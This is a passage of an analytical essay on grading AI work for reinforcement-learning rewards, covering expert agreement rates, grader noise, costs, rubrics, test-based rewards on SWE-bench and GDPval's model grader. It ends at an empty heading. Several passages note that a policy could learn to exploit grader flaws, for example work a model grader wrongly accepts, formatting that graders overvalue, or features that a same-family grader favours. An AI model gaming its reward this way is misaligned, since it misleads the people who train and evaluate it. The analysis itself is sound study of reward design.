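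AI systems now succeed more often, so evaluators would agree less often by chance. The Center for AI Safety reported a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5. Two evaluators judging at random at that rate would agree about 73% of the time, so an agreement rate of 94.4% would be strong evidence of shared judgement. But the Center's update doesn't include a new agreement rate, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard shows the original one beside the new results. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

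On HealthBench, physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance agreement is about 65% and kappa about 0.36. Akyürek and colleagues reported a higher kappa, 0.589, for pairs of experts who applied PRBench's rubrics to answers on 101 law and finance tasks. If the experts marked half the criteria as met, that would correspond to raw agreement of about 79%. (The 93.9% approval rate for PRBench's criteria measures something else. Experts can agree that a criterion belongs in a rubric and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.)

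| Evaluation | What the graders decide | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Model's work, professional's work or tie | 70.8% | About 51%, for the invented split | About 0.40 |
| Remote Labor Index | Would a client accept it? | 94.4% | 94.4% if each accepts 2.9%; 90.5% if each accepts 5% | 0 or 0.41 |
| Remote Labor Index | Which of two AI deliverables is better, or tie | 56.9% | 33% | About 0.35 |
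| HealthBench | Is the criterion met? | 77.5% | About 65% | About 0.36 |
| PRBench | Is the criterion met? | Not reported | Not reported | 0.589 |
| MKA | Is the criterion met? | 99.8% | 57.6% | 0.996 |

Singh and colleagues attribute MKA's result to the criteria, which check such things as calculated values, tolerances and required fields. They also limited the study to criteria with high weights. By contrast, about 70% of HealthBench's shared criteria call for a value judgement, such as whether a response is appropriate.

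Precise criteria can therefore remove nearly all disagreement at the grading stage, but experts may still disagree about quality. One MKA task is to write a report on which council buildings suit rooftop solar panels. Experts could agree that the report ranks five buildings and still disagree about whether the council should rely on it. Some of that disagreement would appear earlier, when experts decide what to put in the rubric, and an agreement rate for grading doesn't measure it.

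### How reliable is one expert, or a panel of three?

A simple model gives a sense of how far to trust a single GDPval verdict. It leaves out ties and assumes that every deliverable has a correct verdict, the consensus that the profession would reach. Each expert matches the consensus with the same probability *q* on every deliverable, and the experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

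q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.82, the probability that a single expert is right. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 92%. A majority of five would be right about 96% of the time. Each extra pair of experts adds less accuracy than the one before.

These numbers depend on the assumption that all deliverables are equally hard to judge. If experts instead always agreed on 42% of deliverables and chose at random on the other 58%, pairs would still agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58/2). But extra votes would be useless, because experts would already agree on the first group and there would be no underlying consensus on the second.

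Both accounts predict that three experts will vote unanimously on 56.5% of deliverables, so that rate can't show which account is right. With five experts, the first account predicts unanimous votes on 38% of deliverables and the second on 46%. OpenAI could test which is right by having five experts grade a sample of deliverables, which would be worth doing before paying for three votes on every deliverable.

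Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 1.9% of the cases in the group with the highest pass rates and 38.5% of those in the group with the lowest. Part of this difference comes from the method, because they used the same votes to measure both quality and disagreement. The pattern was weaker but still present when they left out the vote they were trying to predict.

### Why experts disagree

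Differences in how harshly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement on HealthBench. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being applied accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for each grader's severity would therefore do little to make the reward more consistent.

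Experts may also disagree because of careless mistakes, such as overlooking a wrong figure or skimming the last few pages. Different experts tend to make different mistakes, so extra votes work well against this kind of error. Nobody knows how common it is on HealthBench, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that if physicians grading AI answers are similarly inconsistent, this could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation.

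Graders sometimes disagree because the task is unclear and they interpret it differently. In HealthBench, graders split on 28.0% of cases from prompts that physicians had labelled as missing context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% for prompts without any uncertainty. When the prompt was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they split on 13.4%. Physicians can apparently agree on how to grade answers to medically unsettled questions as long as they understand what is being asked.

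More votes on an unclear task would show which interpretation is most popular, but not which one the client meant, so the person who wrote the task has to clarify it. But clearer tasks would not remove most of the disagreement, because the labels for uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Experts may also want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human preference datasets into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks and different tastes in style, and that standard reward models wrongly treat them all as noise.

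If six lawyers in ten prefer a two-page memo and the other four prefer a longer one with the full reasoning, a reward based on the majority would train the policy to write the short memo every time. Asking a hundred lawyers would measure this split more accurately but wouldn't reduce it. A Bradley–Terry model wouldn't help either, because it gives the two memos the same gap in strength whether the lawyers have firm and opposing preferences or can barely tell the memos apart. It would be better to say in the request that this client wants two pages, so that the lawyers can grade the memo against what the client wants instead of what they like.

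### What grader noise does to training

Random mistakes mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and describe a rule that several of them share. Suppose a grader accepts bad work at a rate *a* and rejects good work at a rate *b*, and that its mistakes depend on nothing else about the work. The difference in average reward between good and bad work then shrinks by the factor

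J = 1 − a − b

In the simple model of GDPval, a single expert is wrong about 18% of the time in either direction, so *J* is about 0.65. With a majority vote of three experts, *J* is about 0.84. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which complicates the rule, but the policy should still learn as long as *J* is above zero.

Three experts therefore provide about 1.3 times as much signal as one, for three times the work. If each expert graded different attempts instead, the run would average over three times as many attempts, reducing random variation by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3). When mistakes are random and attempts are easy to generate, expert time is better spent on new attempts than on second opinions. Extra votes are more worthwhile in an evaluation that has to report an accurate score for a fixed set of deliverables.

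Wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which trained a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with perfect verdicts. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the mistakes were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

Wrong acceptances would have been a serious problem for a policy trained on the early Remote Labor Index. If pairs of evaluators disagreed on 5.6% of deliverables, panels of three would have split on 8.4%, because two of the three pairs in a split panel disagree. No agent succeeded on more than 2.5% of projects, so in most of the splits one evaluator must have accepted work that the other two rejected. A training run that relied on a single evaluator would have given roughly half of its rewards to such work. When success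 is this rare, it is worth paying a second evaluator to check every acceptance.

The effect of a grading mistake also depends on whether it affects one attempt or the whole group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short programming problems and reversed some of the test results. Reversing the results for an entire group of attempts 10% of the time lowered the best score of one model, Qwen3 8B, from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing the results of individual attempts at the same rate lowered it to 0.864. Most settings had only a few runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

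This happens because GRPO compares attempts within a group. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage, but if this happens to one group in ten, the other nine outweigh it and the average update still points the right way. Reversing a single attempt is more harmful because it can turn the best attempt in the group into the worst. Expert mistakes are probably closer to this second kind, since most of the disagreement on HealthBench depended on the particular case. The estimated error rate for a single expert, 18%, is well above the 10% in this experiment, while a majority vote of three experts, at 8%, would be slightly below it.

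Other researchers are less optimistic about noisy rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) re-examined reports that models improve even when trained on wrong answers, and found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Training on truly wrong answers gave worse results, and the proposed remedies for noise did no better than ordinary GRPO. Gupta and Joshi reported a 9-point loss on a mathematics test when all the training answers were wrong.

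These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues, who drew new random errors each time a problem came up. Such errors can average out, as can an expert's slips on individual attempts. A wrong answer key repeats the same mistake every time, so the mistake never averages out, and the same is true of a mistaken criterion in a rubric. Having experts check the rubric is therefore especially valuable before training, when they can still correct it.

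A shared preference among graders can do similar damage. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a small model on school mathematics problems. Reversing 10% of the verdicts did no measurable harm, but a reward that checked only the format of the answer kept just 30% of the possible improvement in one run and 16% in another. If nearly all experts were swayed by attractive formatting, they would agree closely and still produce a reward like the format-only one, so high agreement is not enough to show that a reward measures the right thing.

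### Why noise matters more as the policy improves

A policy's attempts may become more alike as it improves, and the same grading errors then have a much larger effect. In the invented example below, an expert scores four versions of the golf club's reservation procedure early in training and four more later, making the same small errors both times.

| Version | Expert's error | Early quality | Early score | Early advantage | Later quality | Later score | Later advantage |
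|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 | +1.23 | 0.80 | 0.74 | −1.14 |
| B | +0.03 | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 | +1.31 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.58 | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.79 |
| D | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.31 | 0.74 | 0.79 | +0.61 |

With perfect grading, the advantages would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both groups. The early scores produce advantages close to these. In the later group, training pushes the policy away from its best version and towards its worst, almost as strongly as if the differences were real. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, an expert would put two neighbouring versions in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time in the early group and 39% in the later one.

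Expert agreement also falls as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's graders agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. A low win rate raises agreement partly by chance. Leaving out ties, two graders who picked winners at random at the model's win rate would agree 78% of the time about a model that wins 12.5% of its comparisons, like GPT-4o, but only 52% of the time about one that wins 39%, like GPT-5. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if experts judged strong models just as well as weak ones. The rest probably occurs because the better deliverable is harder to identify when the two are closer in quality.

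If so, experts should disagree most when the policy is about as good as the professional, and less once it is clearly better. Replacing the professional's deliverable with a stronger one, as Patwardhan and colleagues suggest, would therefore keep experts grading the cases where they disagree most.

A designer can limit the effect of misleading scores. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages would then lie between about −0.03 and +0.04 in the later group, where the misleading scores would barely change the policy, and between −0.25 and +0.24 in the early group. A designer could also ask for second opinions only when scores are close, or let experts declare a tie. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index often disagreed about whether either of two AI deliverables was better, but they seldom preferred opposite ones. If two attempts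 get the same reward whenever either of two experts calls a tie, the policy will learn only from differences that both experts see.

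## How long does expert grading take, and could a model be trained on it directly?

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a deliverable for GDPval, which makes second opinions hard to arrange. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took only 11.4 minutes to decide whether a client would accept one. Using experts to score even a modest training run would cost tens of millions of dollars at GDPval's pace. It might be affordable at the Remote Labor Index's pace, as long as the quicker verdicts were good enough.

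### Measured times

Patwardhan and colleagues used the grading software to time GDPval's graders, counting only the first time each expert graded a given task. Later deliverables for the same task were probably quicker to grade, because the expert had already read the request and the files. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes, or about 6.7 hours. Grading a deliverable took about 27% as long, so a panel of three graders spent about 5.5 hours in total. At the median wage for each occupation, a review cost $86 on average, and doing the task cost $361. The true costs were probably higher, since OpenAI recruited people with more experience than the median worker.

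Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators for the Remote Labor Index to spend no more than 20 minutes deciding whether to accept a deliverable and 30 minutes comparing two AI deliverables. They took 11.4 and 17.4 minutes on average. The projects took 29 hours on average, much longer than GDPval's tasks, so deciding whether to accept a deliverable took less than 1% as long as the work.

The time limits explain only part of this gap, because most evaluations finished well within them. The AI deliverables also had obvious errors. In an analysis of roughly 400 evaluations, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. Evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw, such as a video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. GDPval's graders more often had two usable documents to compare, and they had to rank them and justify the ranking in detail.

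Careful grading is slow in other fields too. In *Exposía* (2026), a dataset of student research proposals, grading criterion by criterion took one to two hours per proposal. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs and marking where each error occurred.

An evaluator can reject a deliverable after finding one fatal flaw, but should check everywhere such a flaw might be before accepting it. Evaluators in a hurry are therefore more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work, and accepting bad work seems to be the more harmful mistake in training. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as AI work improves, so a fixed time limit would become riskier as training improves the model.

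Faster grading did not obviously reduce agreement. Evaluators comparing two AI deliverables for the Remote Labor Index agreed slightly more often than GDPval's experts, though they took about a sixth as long. But the work they judged had larger flaws, and two hurried graders can agree because they both missed the same mistake.

The time needed to do a GDPval task is less certain than the time needed to grade it. The experts who wrote the tasks reported from memory how long the work had taken, and reviewers in the same occupation checked and corrected their figures. Patwardhan and colleagues give a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours for the same 220 tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours, based on later estimates by the data company Snorkel AI. Snorkel's experts did the tasks again without AI, and their times covered reading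 the request, using the files, doing the work and checking it. If the lower figure is right, grading a typical deliverable takes most of the time needed to produce one.

### The cost of a training run

One model's GDPval score is based on 1,980 comparisons. At 109 minutes each, they take about 3,600 hours of expert time and cost $170,000, or somewhat less if experts work faster on tasks they have seen before. An AI company can afford this for an important evaluation.

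A modest training run might have 500 steps, with the policy making eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per step, for a total of 256,000 deliverables. The table shows what grading them would cost at the speeds measured for the two evaluations, using GDPval's average cost of about $47 an hour for both.

| How experts grade the 256,000 deliverables | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GDPval review each | 465,000 | $22 million |
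| Three GDPval reviews each | 1.4 million | $66 million |
| One Remote Labor Index verdict each | 49,000 | $2.3 million |
| Remote Labor Index comparisons of all 28 pairs in each group of eight | 260,000 | $12 million |

If each deliverable received one GDPval review, the run would need about 230 people working full time for a year. A run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which used 5.3 million scores, would need 9.7 million hours of review and cost about $460 million.

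Hiring more experts could shorten the run to about six months at best. Each step produces 512 deliverables, so 512 experts could grade them all at once. They could complete four rounds in an eight-hour day, so the 500 steps would take 125 working days. Adding more experts wouldn't help, because the policy must be updated on the current scores before it makes its next attempts. In practice, each round would last until the slowest grader finished, and the company would need enough spare experts in every occupation to cover whichever tasks came up. Expensive hardware would sit idle for most of that time unless the company trained on older attempts, whose scores are less useful.

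With this arrangement, the eight graders who score each group of attempts may also differ in how strictly they grade. Having one expert grade every attempt at a task would avoid that, and the expert would read the files only once. If each attempt after the first took half as long to grade, the expert would need about eight hours per group, and the total would fall to about 260,000 hours. But the policy would complete only one step per working day, so the run would last two years.

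Experts could therefore train a model directly only if the run were very small or the work quick to judge. At 11.4 minutes per verdict, 512 evaluators could finish the 500 steps in 12 working days. But that speed depended on 2025's agents failing in obvious ways, which training is supposed to fix.

### When reviewing AI work saves time

Some of the cost would disappear if professionals reviewed AI work as part of their jobs, since their decisions to use or redo it could also serve as grades. They would have a reason to do this only if it saved them time. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough:

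expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

*M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time for the review, *w* is the model's chance of beating the human deliverable, and *H* is the time the professional would need without AI. Trying the model saves time when this total is less than *H*, which happens when

w > (M + R) / H

Reviewing a model's output takes about 109 minutes, and doing the task without the model takes 404. The models took only a few minutes, so trying one first saves time if it wins more than about 27% of its comparisons (109/404). GPT-4o won 12.5%, so a professional who tried it first would take about 464 minutes on average, 60 more than without it. GPT-5 won 39%, which lowers the average to about 360 minutes and saves 44.

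A professional could also ask for another attempt after each failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected time for up to *n* attempts is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

The threshold for saving time doesn't depend on how many attempts the professional allows. More attempts save more time above the threshold and waste more time below it. With no limit on attempts, GPT-5 would make the professional 1.39 times as fast, and GPT-4o would make them less than half as fast.

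The result depends heavily on *H*, which is uncertain. Using Snorkel's median of 2.34 hours with the same 109-minute review raises the threshold from 27% to about 78%, though this is only a rough figure because it mixes a median with a mean. In the other direction, the formula treats a tie or a slightly weaker deliverable as a failure, though a busy professional might use either. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. GDPval's graders had a finished human deliverable to compare with the model's, which someone reviewing AI work on the job would not have.

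Grades collected this way would therefore be cheapest for work that models already do fairly well. An AI company would have to pay for reviews of the work models usually get wrong, where training can improve them most.

### Getting more from each expert hour

One way to use fewer experts is to train a reward model on grades they have already given. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two computer-science exams. Five small open models, fine-tuned on about 3,900 graded answers, agreed with a pair of human graders at least as well as another human grader did. At GDPval's grading speed, 3,900 grades would take about 7,100 hours, or 1.5% of the time for the training run above. OpenAI's published results for seven models already required more than three times 3,900 comparisons. OpenAI also trained an experimental grader to imitate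 GDPval's experts.

Exams are easier to grade than professional work because every student answers the same questions, so the grader can learn what good answers look like. A reward model for professional work has to judge tasks it has never seen. The policy's work also changes during training, so grades of its early attempts become less useful for judging later ones, and experts have to keep grading new attempts.

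Experts can instead write a rubric for each task, which a model grader then applies to every attempt. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the time and money this took for software that turns doctors' conversations with patients into clinical notes. Clinicians spent 919 hours, or 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 for each accepted rubric. The team then used 1,646 of the rubrics to produce more than 216,000 scores for seven versions of the software. That works out to about 15 seconds of clinician time per score, and the figure falls each time the rubrics are reused.

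Shah and colleagues also tested whether each rubric captured its author's judgement. Before writing a rubric, the clinician read three to five AI-written notes for the case and chose the best and the worst. A model grader then used the finished rubric to score both notes three times, and the team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The test is easy to run and would suit a training reward, but it checks only whether a rubric can tell the best note from the worst, which is the easiest distinction. When two clinicians' rubrics for the same case were used to rank ten notes, the rankings agreed only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This means that, excluding ties, the two rubrics put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, and a GRPO reward depends on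 that order.

Rubrics for larger deliverables take more work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) had investment bankers write rubrics for 100 tasks that take a banker five hours on average, and released them in a form that can be used for reinforcement learning. The rubrics average 150 criteria. At one minute per criterion, a banker would need two and a half hours to grade a deliverable, so a model applies the rubrics instead. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of PowerPoint tasks, two models drafted the rubrics and six experts spent about 150 hours correcting them.

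Writing rubrics would take far less expert time than grading every attempt, even if each rubric took hours. If the 500-step run used 1,000 different tasks and an expert spent five hours on each rubric, the rubrics would take 5,000 hours, about 1% of the time needed for individual reviews. The model grader might not have to be expensive. In an experiment with exam answers, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap models gave much the same scores as costly ones when they had a rubric. Without one, scores rose and the graders agreed less with one another. However, nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained, and a legal memo or a slide deck has no official answer.

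A third approach sends experts only the cases that a model grader is unsure about. According to *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found in 2025 that models could replace 9% to 33% of manual labelling in software engineering this way without significantly changing agreement between graders. Removing a third of the reviews from the training run would still leave more than 300,000 hours of expert work. To bring the total below 5,000 hours, the model grader would have to grade about 99% of cases alone. Experts would also never see the cases that the model grader confidently gets wrong, and a policy could learn to produce more work of that kind.

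Random checks can catch those mistakes. Suppose a model grader gives 5,000 deliverables an average score of 0.70, and experts regrade a random 200 of them and score them 0.06 lower on average. The corrected estimate is then

average of all the model's scores + average of (expert's score − model's score) in the sample = 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64

Estimating the correction takes fewer expert grades when the model's errors are more consistent. If the difference between the model's score and the expert's has a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 200 gives the correction a standard error of about 0.014.

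Subtracting a model grader's average error from every score may leave errors that matter. In *ProfBench* (2025), an evaluation with rubrics for professional work, the model grader scored o3 higher than human graders did by 0.8 points and DeepSeek's R1-0528 higher by 0.7, but scored Grok 4 lower by 1.3. These errors average almost zero, so subtracting the average would barely change the scores, and o3's lead over Grok 4 would stay at 3.0 points, compared with 0.9 under human graders.

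Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change GRPO's advantages, so the designer would need to find out which features of a deliverable the model grader overvalues. For example, if the grader gives 0.02 more than experts do for every extra page, the designer could subtract 0.02 per page before computing the advantages. Experts could regrade 100 random deliverables every 50 steps to keep such corrections up to date. Over the whole run, this would take about 1,800 hours and cost about $86,000, or 0.4% of the cost of having experts grade everything. Each check would measure a pass rate to within about ten percentage points, so it would reveal only a large drift.

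### A reward from a hundred expert grades

In October 2026, a team at the investment company Vanguard published a method that combines a fixed amount of expert grading with a reusable rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. A search system then retrieves passages for the query, and another model answers the question from them. Only the rewriting model changes during training. The method has four steps:

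1. **Collect judgements.** Experts grade about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites. The sample includes rewrites that copied the question and rewrites that changed it, as well as searches that found the answer and searches that missed it. The expert gives each pair 0, 1 or 2 for whether the retrieved passages answer the question, then explains the result with four further scores on the same scale.
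2. **Write the rubric.** The four explanations become weighted criteria in the instructions for a model grader. They are whether the query keeps the user's meaning (0.35), includes the important names, dates and terms (0.25), is specific enough (0.25), and is a single clean line (0.15).
3. **Validate it.** Before training, the team checks the model grader's scores against the experts' grades. The rubric has to separate strong rewrites from weak ones and put them in the order the experts preferred.
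4. **Train.** The policy makes eight attempts at each question, and GRPO uses the rubric score as part of the reward.

The full reward is

R = a × R_retrieval + (1 − a) × R_rubric

A program computes the retrieval part. It gives more credit when passages containing the answer appear near the top of the results, and less when the query drops important words or is badly formed. The rubric part is the weighted average of the scores on the four criteria, each divided by 2. Bansal and colleagues tried making the rubric part 15%, 30% and 45% of the total.

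Suppose the question is "when did the guy who wrote Dracula die". The query "Bram Stoker date of death" might get 2 on every criterion, for a rubric score of 1.00, while "Dracula author death date" might get 1 for names and 1 for specificity, for a score of 0.75. If neither search finds the answer, a hit-or-miss reward gives both queries 0. If the rubric makes up 15% of the reward, they get 0.150 and 0.113, so the policy can still learn that the first query was better.

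Bansal and colleagues trained on about 79,000 questions. At eight attempts each, that is roughly 630,000 rewrites, or more than 6,000 for every expert grade. The table gives their main results. The last column is the share of groups whose attempts received different rewards, measured on the model before training.

| Search query | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 | Groups with different rewards |
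|---|---|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 71.9% | 83.3% | Not applicable |
| Rewrite, trained on hit or miss | 68.0% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Rewrite, trained on the retrieval part only | 71.9% | 82.0% | 41.4% |
| Rewrite, trained on the retrieval part and the rubric (15%) | 74.0% | 83.9% | 44.6% |

The automatic retrieval score supplied most of the variation in rewards, and the rubric added only about three percentage points. But training on the retrieval score alone produced queries no better than the user's own words. Adding the experts' criteria improved the queries, which suggests that what the criteria rewarded mattered more than how finely they divided the scores. The gain was similar at all three weights. Two model graders that weren't used in training and didn't see the rubric also preferred the resulting answers by a small margin.

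The six-point improvement over hit-or-miss training overstates the benefit, because that training made queries worse than the unchanged question. The gain over the unchanged question was only 2.1 points in the top three results and 0.6 in the top ten. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the runs with finer rewards replaced groups whose scores were all the same and the hit-or-miss run did not. The comparison with and without the rubric doesn't have this problem.

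The validation step is the weakest part of the evidence. Bansal and colleagues describe the 100 expert grades as held out, but they also drew examples from them for the model grader's instructions, so the grader had already seen some of the answers. They don't report how often it agreed with the experts. Even with 100 fresh grades, an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine points, too wide to tell a good grader from a mediocre one. The experiment also used general-knowledge questions and general criteria instead of financial ones, so it hasn't yet shown that the method captures professional expertise.

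Professional deliverables would need more than one rubric. The four criteria for a search query apply to any question, but a lease memo and a floor plan have little in common. Collecting 100 grades in each of GDPval's 44 occupations would take about 8,000 hours and cost $380,000, less than 2% of the cost of reviewing every deliverable in the 500-step run. Doubling the number of grades would leave a separate set for validation. Bansal and colleagues also recommend periodic regrading by experts, because a rubric that works on the original sample may fit other work less well.

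## Can tests or model graders stand in for the experts?

Automatic tests and AI models can grade far more work than experts, but they accept work that experts would reject. In software, where tests are most common, maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI-written code that passes the tests. OpenAI's model grader for GDPval agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with one another, but it probably made about 40% more mistakes than a single expert.

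### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software projects already have expert graders. When a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project's shared code. SWE-bench Verified, a popular evaluation of 500 real issues from such projects, uses automated tests instead of a maintainer. An AI agent gets credit for an issue if its code passes the tests that accompanied the original human fix.

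*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the research organisation METR, compared the program's results with maintainers' judgments. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written the code. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

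Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR then expressed every score as a percentage of this human baseline, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR's unadjusted figures imply that maintainers would have merged about 37% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

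Some of the rejected code worked but was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. Other changes broke something elsewhere or failed to fix the issue. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. Fussiness over the last details therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap.

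A reward based on these tests would give full marks to all of this code. After adjusting for the human baseline, the tests passed a little over a third of the code that maintainers would reject and seldom failed code that they would accept. Under the rule that Gupta and Joshi describe, these rates give a *J* of roughly 0.6, close to the 0.65 for a single GDPval expert. But an expert's errors vary from one attempt to the next and can average out over a training run, whereas the tests never penalize untidiness, so the reward would give the policy no incentive to write tidier code.

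METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, shows which faults the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
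|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Attempts that passed the tests were more likely to get the main function right, but they had the other faults nearly as often as attempts that failed. If a GRPO group had similar results, a test-based reward would train the policy to write working code but do little to improve its documentation or formatting. Only four attempts passed, so the percentages are very rough. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the code that passed, about a third of the time the original maintainers spent on the whole task.

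Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request check one specific change, so they may fail a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's newer study, where maintainers reviewed AI code that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one. However, people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, so a company that turned unscreened pull requests into training tasks would probably find more.

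A program can't easily check whether documentation is clear or code is needlessly long. FrontierCode 2.0, which is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change, therefore supplements its tests with a rubric that a model applies.

### GDPval's model grader

Few GDPval tasks have anything like a test suite. OpenAI instead trained a version of GPT-5 to compare deliverables as its experts do and give the same kind of verdict. The grader works in a sealed environment where it can open files and run Python.

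Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by the model grader. Some tasks, such as those that involve finding and downloading music, require internet access, which the grader lacks. Three software tasks need programming languages other than Python. The grader also lacks some fonts, so certain documents look different from what a client would see, and it handles sounds other than speech poorly. A training run that relied on this grader would have to leave such tasks to experts or omit them.

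On the remaining tasks, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. OpenAI used the same formula for both figures. The five-point gap understates the difference between the grader and a human expert, because both are compared with experts whose own verdicts are often wrong.

The consensus model from the discussion of expert disagreement gives an idea of the real difference. In that model, a single expert matches the profession's consensus about 82% of the time. If the model grader matches it with probability *g* and makes its mistakes independently, it agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

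g × 0.82 + (1 − g) × 0.18 = 0.66

The solution is *g* ≈ 0.75. The table compares this with other graders under the same assumptions.

| Grader | Matches the consensus | Agrees with a single expert |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI's model grader | 75% | 66% |
| One expert | 82% | 71% |
| Majority of three experts | 92% | 77% |
| Perfect grader | 100% | 82% |

A perfect grader would agree with single experts only 82% of the time, so the model grader's 66% is about halfway between guessing and perfection. The model grader is wrong on about 25% of deliverables, compared with 18% for a single expert. Its *J* is about 0.5, lower than an expert's but well above zero. Because it costs a tiny fraction of what an expert does, it could be a good bargain if its mistakes were random.

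The estimate depends on the model of expert disagreement. Under the alternative account, in which experts always agree on 42% of deliverables and choose at random on the rest, the grader would be right on about 88% of the clear cases, while experts would be right on all of them. If the grader has learned the experts' mistakes, such as favoring attractive formatting, its true accuracy is lower under either account.

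The grader agreed with experts most often on work from the least capable models, as a second expert did, but chance agreement is more likely on that work. A grader that always preferred the professional's work could agree with experts on as many as 87.5% of GPT-4o's deliverables, yet it would be useless as a reward because it would give every model deliverable the same score.

### When the grader is a relative of the policy

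The grader agreed less with experts on the stronger OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses, a tendency known as self-preference. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models, which could explain part of the drop. But the grader came closest to matching the experts' own agreement rate on models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the study. The difficulty of judging good work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

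An AI company training a policy will often have a grader from the same model family available. A constant preference for that family's work would inflate the policy's scores without changing GRPO's advantages. The preference would matter if it depended on something that varies between attempts, such as a phrase or memo layout common in the family's work. Training would then make the policy use those features more, whether or not clients liked them. The company would also have trouble noticing, because the usual sign of success, a rising win rate, would come from the same grader.

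### Panels of graders

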